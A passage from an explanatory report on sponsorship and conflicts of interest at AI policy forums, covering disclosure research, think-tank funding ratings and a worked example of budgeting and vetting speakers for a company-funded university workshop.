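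An unrestricted grant gives the sponsor less control over an event than earmarked support does, and most codes rightly prefer it. But a disclosure rule that covers only earmarked money would miss such grants. An AI forum should therefore disclose both its own sponsors and the general funders of the organisation behind it, at least those who stand to gain or lose from the rules under discussion.

### Late and missing forms

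For NPR's *When judges get free trips to luxury resorts, disclosure is spotty* (2024), reporters used Virginia's records law to get the attendance lists for eight George Mason events between 2021 and 2023, then compared them with the judges' filings. In nearly 40 cases, a judge had not properly reported a trip within 30 days, and the forms appeared months or years late, after NPR asked about them. In 13 cases, judges had also left the trip off their annual financial statements.

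NPR found no sign that anyone meant to deceive. One judge said "It looks like we blew it", and some court clerks blamed the software. The director of the office that administers the federal courts had also missed the deadline. But a late form is not much use to someone deciding whether to ask a judge to step aside from a case. The Center for Public Integrity had earlier checked filings from 2008 to 2012 and found many incomplete, missing or hard to find. The Las Vegas Review-Journal later found that Nevada state judges had also failed to report George Mason trips.

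All three checks relied on someone outside the system, and NPR's would have failed with a private host, which can withhold its attendance list. A scheme that relies on guests to report will probably miss many who don't, unless the organiser publishes its own list to check against.

Searching the records for "AI" may return seminars on other subjects. The national list that U.S. Courts published in February 2026 includes two George Mason seminars called "AI on the Economics of Information", which cover advertising, privacy and data security. "AI" here apparently stands for "Advanced Institute", the title of an earlier seminar on the same subjects.

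### Whether disclosure helps the listener

All these schemes assume that people who know about a conflict of interest will allow for it. Psychologists have tested this, with discouraging results.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known experiment, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, in 2005. Students had to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had been able to study the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Some of the students whose advisers wanted a high estimate were told about the incentive. These are approximate averages:

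| What the adviser was paid for | Adviser's suggestion | Student's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16 | $14 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the students warier, and they went about $6 below the advice instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the students' estimates were higher than they would have been without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount the advice, and because they feel free to do so once listeners have been warned.

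In a 2012 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the funder and the quality of the method. Of these doctors, 269 replied. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. The doctors marked down rigorous company trials as well as weak ones. Some discount makes sense even for a rigorous trial, because the company may have chosen a convenient question or left other results unpublished. But the doctors seem to have used the funder's name as a general reason for doubt, when they could have looked at how the researchers ran the trial.

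Later studies have not settled which reaction is more common:

- Ismayilov and Potters (2013) ran a similar advice experiment and gave their result in the title, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*.
- Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people can trust an adviser less after a disclosure and yet feel more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.
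- In 2019 Leslie John and colleagues reported a trial at a medical journal, covering about 3,000 reviews. Telling reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest made no difference to how they rated the papers.
- Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisers the option of turning down the conflict. Those who would have had to disclose it were more likely to avoid it.

These experiments concern advice on a single question from one person or paper. An official at a policy event has a harder task, because they may be hearing the subject explained for the first time, and a disclosure shows which way a speaker might lean but not by how much. If the official can't tell whether an estimate of a safety test's cost is 10 percent too high or three times the true figure, they have no sensible way to correct it. They can ignore the estimate, even though it may be accurate, or accept it. A second estimate from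 someone with a different interest would help more than a longer disclosure.

Disclosure helps even less with choices about the agenda. A health official in Rio who knew about Coca-Cola's money could have been suspicious of claims about exercise, but could not have known what a missing talk on sugar would have said.

The experiments suggest that organisers should disclose speakers' funding in the programme, so that speakers don't have to confess it themselves, and send the programme out before the event. Officials should not have to endorse anything at the event. The finding that people avoid conflicts they would have to disclose is probably the best argument for publishing sponsorship terms, since an organiser who knows that critics will read the agreement has a reason not to promise the sponsor a session. Publishing the terms also helps people who were not at the event, because a journalist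 or a competing company may have the time and knowledge to check a claim when a guest does not.

### What an AI forum should publish

Robertson and colleagues proposed that drug companies report speakers' names, fees and other ties to the sponsor, as well as the sponsor's role in choosing topics and speakers. An AI forum could adapt that list and add information missing from the Coca-Cola emails and the judges' forms.

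| What to publish | What it lets a reader find out |
|---|---|
| Each sponsor's contribution, including staff time, travel, premises and computing | Whether a logo represents $2,500 or $100,000 |
| Each contribution as a share of the event's budget | Whether the event could have gone ahead without it |
| The original donor behind any intermediary | Whether two sponsors are really one |
| The organisation's general funders with a stake in the subject | Whether an interested company pays the organiser's salary in another way |
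| The signed agreement, with its conditions and benefits | Whether the sponsor received sessions, seats or introductions |
| Money that speakers and committee members have had from interested companies in the past two years | Whether a company supports people on the programme without sponsoring the event |
| The sponsor's suggestions and what the organiser did with them | Whether the money came with advice, and whether the organiser took it |

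Organisers should disclose each sponsor's share of the budget as well as the amount, because $25,000 would be a small part of the budget for a conference of thousands but could cover most of a small workshop. They should estimate the share when they send invitations, so that officials can decline, and correct it when the accounts are final. It is better to publish the figures in a spreadsheet than in a PDF. A copy in a university repository will remain available longer than the event's website, and longer than the three years for which American courts keep their disclosure forms.

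A small charity may need a day or two to assemble this information, and a speaker may not want strangers to know about a consultancy fee. Speakers could report payments in broad bands, as long as the bands start near zero. Donors to unpopular causes may also have good reason to fear harassment. The organiser can keep a private person's address secret, but if a company with a stake in AI policy, or its owner, insists on anonymity, a forum for officials should refuse the money.

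### What the ratings measure

Several groups rate think tanks on how openly they report their funding. In the 2010s, Transparify gave think tanks around the world up to five stars, with the top rating for those that listed all their donors, the amounts given and the projects funded. In Britain, Who Funds You? grades think tanks from A to E. The Quincy Institute looked at 50 leading American foreign policy think tanks and counted nine as fully transparent, 23 as partly transparent and 18 as disclosing nothing.

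Ratings like these cost little to produce and give think tanks a reason to improve, because an organisation can raise its grade by publishing a list it already has. But they assess an organisation's yearly accounts, not its events. A think tank could earn the top grade and still let a sponsor choose a panel, since none of the three ratings covers suggestions from sponsors. A low grade also isn't evidence that a sponsor interfered.

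Most AI forums would do only moderately well on disclosure. FAccT and AIES publish their sponsors' names and sponsorship prices, but not what each sponsor paid. For the other forums, the known sums come mostly from funders' records, so philanthropic grants are easier to trace than corporate sponsorship. Google lists the policy groups that its American public policy team supports but not the amounts, so its list is less detailed than Coca-Cola's once was. None of the forums appears to publish its sponsorship agreements or its sponsors' suggestions.

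Confidentiality clauses can prevent disclosure. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know. Epoch disclosed the funding that December, around the time OpenAI announced a model with a record score on the test. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that the contract had barred them from disclosing it earlier and that they should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. An organiser can avoid this problem by asking for the right to disclose the funding at the start, before discussing the sum, when walking away is easiest.

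## A worked example: a workshop on AI rules part-funded by an AI company

The university, the company and every figure not credited to a source in this example are invented. A university plans a two-day workshop on who should be held responsible for harm that AI systems cause. It expects 60 guests, including 20 officials, and a cost of $240,000. The university has $50,000 of its own, and a public research council has granted $40,000. An AI company offers the remaining $150,000, or 62.5 percent of the budget. The company asks for one panel and sends a list of 25 people it would like the university to invite.

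### What the money buys

The table sets the planned workshop beside a smaller one that the university could run on its own $90,000.

| Item | Two days, 60 guests | One day, 30 guests |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | $45,000 | $18,000 |
| Hotel and meals | $45,000 | $9,000 |
| Rooms, sound, interpreters, live stream | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Staff | $70,000 | $38,000 |
| Fees for speakers and critics | $20,000 | $10,000 |
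| Editing and outside review of the report | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Reserve | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $240,000 | $90,000 |

The full budget is slightly generous but realistic. Wilton Park, a British government agency that hosts policy conferences, charges £90,000 to £100,000 for two or three days with about 45 guests, excluding travel. Its *Event Funding Agreement* (2025) with Britain's business ministry priced a three-day event for 50 people at £120,585. At these rates and $1.30 to the pound, 60 guests would cost between $156,000 and $188,000. For travel, a form filed with the U.S. House for Stanford's 2023 AI boot camp lists $666 for a return flight and $190 for ground transport, so 50 such journeys would cost about $43,000. Hotel prices vary more. GSA's *FY 2027 per diem highlights*, which sets travel rates for American federal employees, allows $181 a day for a room and meals in most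 places and more in 295 expensive areas.

The research council's $40,000 should be just about enough to pay for the officials, so that none of them travels at the company's expense. LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA* lists 24 congressional trips to the first boot camp at a total of $51,349, or about $2,140 each, for three nights rather than the two planned here. This arrangement helps officials comply with gift rules, but it does little for independence, because the company's money would still pay for everything else.

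### The offer of $150,000

The university has four options.

| Option | What it costs | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all $150,000 | Nothing in cash, but one company pays 62.5 percent | The agreement and the published budget share |
| Accept $60,000, a 25 percent cap | $90,000 to raise elsewhere | Letters to other funders, and each one's share |
| Refuse, and hold the smaller workshop | 30 places and the second day | The letter of refusal |
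| Refuse, and postpone | Probably nine months or more | Applications to other funders |

A 25 percent cap on a $240,000 budget limits each funder to $60,000, so the workshop needs at least four funders, and more if any of them gives less than the limit. The university, the research council and the company would provide $150,000 between them. The remaining $90,000 is more than any one funder may give, so the university needs two more, for a total of five.

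Finding other funders takes time. The Computing Community Consortium, which supports research workshops in American computer science, tells applicants to expect at least nine months between proposal and event (CCC, 2024). A foundation might be quicker. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University AI Economic Impacts Workshop* records a gift of $120,000 for a single workshop, but that would be half of this budget, so the cap would rule it out too. A second AI company could fill part of the gap, subject to a limit on the industry's combined share.

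The smaller workshop would have ten fewer officials, no interpreters and no second day, when guests could challenge the first day's claims after a night to think about them. Staff would also have less time to find speakers the organisers do not already know. The fees that bring in critics would be the easiest thing to cut next. Still, a workshop with ten officials that is independent of the company may be worth more than one with 20 that the company mostly paid for.

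The university decides to accept $60,000 and gives itself four months to find the other $90,000. If it fails, it will return the company's money and hold the smaller workshop.

### The panel and the guest list

Giving the company a panel would cost the university no money but would put a clause about the panel in the agreement. Refusing might lose the university the whole gift. The university instead invites one of the company's engineers to explain how the company tests its models, in a session that the programme committee designs and the engineer does not chair. If the company then cuts its offer from $60,000 to $20,000, the university has learned that the panel was worth about $40,000 to the company.

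Such requests from sponsors are normal in other settings. Wilton Park's contract promised the ministry a speaking slot in a plenary session and two free places. The ministry could nominate participants, and the two sides jointly approved the programme and guest list. Those terms suit a ministry consulting people about its own small business strategy. At a university workshop on rules for AI companies, they would give an AI company joint control over who discusses its obligations.

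The committee finishes and dates its own guest list before anyone opens the company's. Eleven of the company's 25 names are on both lists. The committee considers the other 14, invites three and notes why. This takes an afternoon, and the published list shows which names the company suggested. The company's list is also evidence of whom it wants to meet. If it includes an official who is investigating the company, the university should tell that official before the invitation goes out.

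### If the company withdraws a month before

By then the university has spent or committed $145,000 on staff, flights, rooms and hotels. Had it accepted the full $150,000 without a binding agreement, it would have only $90,000 to pay those bills. Cancelling would leave it $55,000 in debt, and going ahead would leave it $150,000 short. The organisers would know this from the day they booked the hotel, so they would find it hard to refuse if the company asked them to soften a session title.

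Limiting refunds, as Wilton Park's agreement does, is one way to reduce the risk, but it protects an organiser much better if the money is already in its account. Under that agreement, a funder that withdraws three months before the event gets 75 percent of its money back. The refund falls to 50 percent with at least two months' notice, 10 percent with at least one month's, and nothing after that. On these terms, a company that withdrew from a $150,000 commitment exactly a month ahead would forfeit $135,000. But the ministry had to pay only 20 percent on signing, and the second payment was due after the event. If the invented company had paid on the same schedule, the university would hold $30,000 and have to pursue the company for the other $105,000.

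Under the cap, the organisers would still have $180,000 if the company withdrew, even if the university recovered nothing. Dropping the interpreters and live stream would save $17,000, and the reserve would cover $10,000. The remaining $33,000 would have to come from the university, so the organisers ask the dean for a written guarantee of that amount before they announce the date. The university pays nothing under the guarantee unless the company withdraws. If the dean refuses, the organisers should plan the smaller workshop from the start.

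### Six funded speakers out of eight

The committee has now chosen eight speakers, six of whom have received money from AI companies in the past two years. Whether that is surprising depends on how common such funding is among qualified experts.

Suppose the committee had picked eight experts at random from a field in which a share p have company funding. There are 28 ways to choose which six of the eight are funded, eight ways to choose which seven, and one way for all eight to be. The chance of six or more is therefore

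P = 28 × p⁶ × (1 − p)² + 8 × p⁷ × (1 − p) + p⁸

If 30 percent of experts have company funding, the three terms are 0.0100, 0.0012 and 0.0001, which add up to about 1.1 percent. That is roughly one line-up in ninety, so the committee should check how it chose these names. If 70 percent have funding, the terms are 0.2965, 0.1977 and 0.0576, which add up to about 55 percent, so the same line-up would not be unusual.

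In the second case the test misses the problem because it only compares the line-up with the field. When companies fund most of the field, a typical line-up consists mostly of people they fund, and the officials in the audience hear the same six speakers either way. Even a line-up in which all eight speakers were funded would occur by chance 5.8 percent of the time. That is above the 5 percent threshold researchers commonly use for a surprising result, so no line-up could fail the test.

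The answer also depends on what counts as funding. *The Grey Hoodie Project* examined the careers of 267 computer science professors at four leading North American universities, 118 of whom had not published enough to show whether companies had funded them. Putting its shares into the formula gives very different results:

| What counts as a tie to a big technology company | Share of professors | Chance of six or more in eight |
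|---|---|---|
| Direct funding, counting unknown cases as unfunded | 29% | 0.9% |
| Direct funding, leaving out unknown cases | 52% | 17% |
| Any funding or job, including as a student, leaving out unknown cases | 84% | 88% |

These figures are from 2020 or earlier and cover only elite departments. More recent studies look at papers rather than the share of experts with funding, so their figures can't be used as p. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) found that 10 percent of papers at ten top AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged industry funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 27.65 percent of papers about language processing had an author employed by a company, and that the share was more than a third in 2024.

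Well-known people are also more likely to have ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 papers in leading journals. Only 21 percent of the authors had recent ties to a social media company, but those with six or more of the papers almost always did. A line-up with six funded speakers would be a one-in-600 event at the rate for all the authors, but would be expected at the rate for the most published ones. A committee that invites famous people could therefore end up with this line-up without the sponsor's involvement.

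The committee also has to use the same method to look for ties among its speakers and in the field. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public records and found that the records revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded them. An organiser who reads speakers' CVs but takes p from published declarations will see an excess of ties among the speakers that may not exist. Relying on declarations for both would miss most of the ties. Of the papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie that the journal's rules covered. Ties also go undisclosed in AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of one policy article's 17 authors had company affiliations that the article did not disclose.

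When the whole field has industry money, it works better to count only the speakers with grants from the sponsor. Four of the six funded speakers have them. If 15 percent of experts do, a random choice of speakers would include four or more about 2 percent of the time, however many others have grants from the sponsor's rivals. The committee replaces two of the four with a product liability lawyer and an insurer, which requires about $5,000 in fees and a technical briefing. That leaves two speakers with the sponsor's grants, and a random choice would include at least two about a third of the time. The university publishes every speaker's funding beside their talk.

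### What the count misses

A committee can meet the required count and still run a slanted workshop, so someone outside the committee should compare the records from each stage.

The January call for proposals listed six questions, but the June programme omits one: whether people harmed by an AI system may see the developer's test results. According to the minutes, the committee received too few good proposals on this question. The files contain nine proposals on it. The committee may have judged all nine weak, or it may have worried about the sponsor. Restoring the question would take an hour from another session. If the committee decides against restoring it, it should state in the programme that it dropped the question and explain why.

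Next, the reviewer checks the critics' topics. Of the speakers without company money, the two most critical of the industry have been given the history of product liability and an after-dinner talk, while funded speakers discuss who should pay compensation. *The Grey Hoodie Project* quotes an account of a conference that Google sponsored and helped to plan, where the company wanted a "token Google critic, capable of giving some semblance of balance". To avoid this kind of tokenism, the committee moves one critic into the session on compensation.

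Funding can also be unevenly spread across subjects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that ties were especially common in research on people sharing misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. They could not show that funding caused the difference, but an organiser should still count funded speakers separately for each question.

Finally, the reviewer checks who saw the draft report. Three weeks after the workshop, a university fundraiser who hopes for a second gift sends the draft to the company as a courtesy. The company returns 14 comments, and an editor who doesn't know where they came from accepts three. The reviewer learns this from the document's version history and the fundraiser's email. The editors check the three changes against their notes, reverse one and publish all 14 comments with the report, which delays publication by a week.

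### A checklist for the organiser

| When | What to do | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeking money | Publish the draft questions and ask people with opposing interests what is missing | The dated draft and their replies |
| Before seeking money | Price a smaller event that needs no interested sponsor | Both budgets |
| Before accepting | Set limits on each sponsor's share and on each industry's | Each funder's share |
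| Before accepting | Ask who is behind each gift and who recommended it | The answers |
| Before signing | Remove sessions, seats, introductions and secrecy from the terms | The signed agreement |
| Before announcing the date | Collect the money, or get a guarantee that covers its loss | The receipt or guarantee |
| Before inviting anyone | Finish the guest list before opening the sponsor's | Both lists |
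| Before inviting anyone | Arrange for officials' agencies or a neutral funder to pay their travel | The payment records |
| Before confirming speakers | Check their CVs and ask about funding, then count ties for each question | The completed forms |
| Before printing the programme | Compare it with the call, and check what critics will speak about | A list of changes, with reasons |
| Before the event | Send guests the funding details, with time to decline | The dated email |
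| After the event | Keep the draft from the sponsor, and record dissent | The version history |
| After the event | Publish the final accounts and the sponsor's suggestions | A copy in a repository |

### A checklist for an invited official or speaker

The U.S. House of Representatives asks organisations that pay for congressional trips why they chose the place and the hotel, what a night there costs, and whether they arranged the event specifically for congressional guests. Anyone with an invitation can ask similar questions, and a few more:

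1. Who is paying for the event, how much, and what share of the budget is that?
2. Who is paying for my travel and room, and would I be comfortable seeing the bill in a newspaper?
3. Does any funder have a case, application or contract before my office?
4. Did a sponsor suggest me, my topic or the other guests?
5. Who will argue against the sponsor's position, and in which session?
6. Will a sponsor's staff be at the meals, and has anyone paid for a place there?
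7. Will the report name me or imply that I agree with it, and who sees the draft?

An official who gets no answer to the first question should decline. A speaker can agree to come on condition that the organiser publishes the answer.
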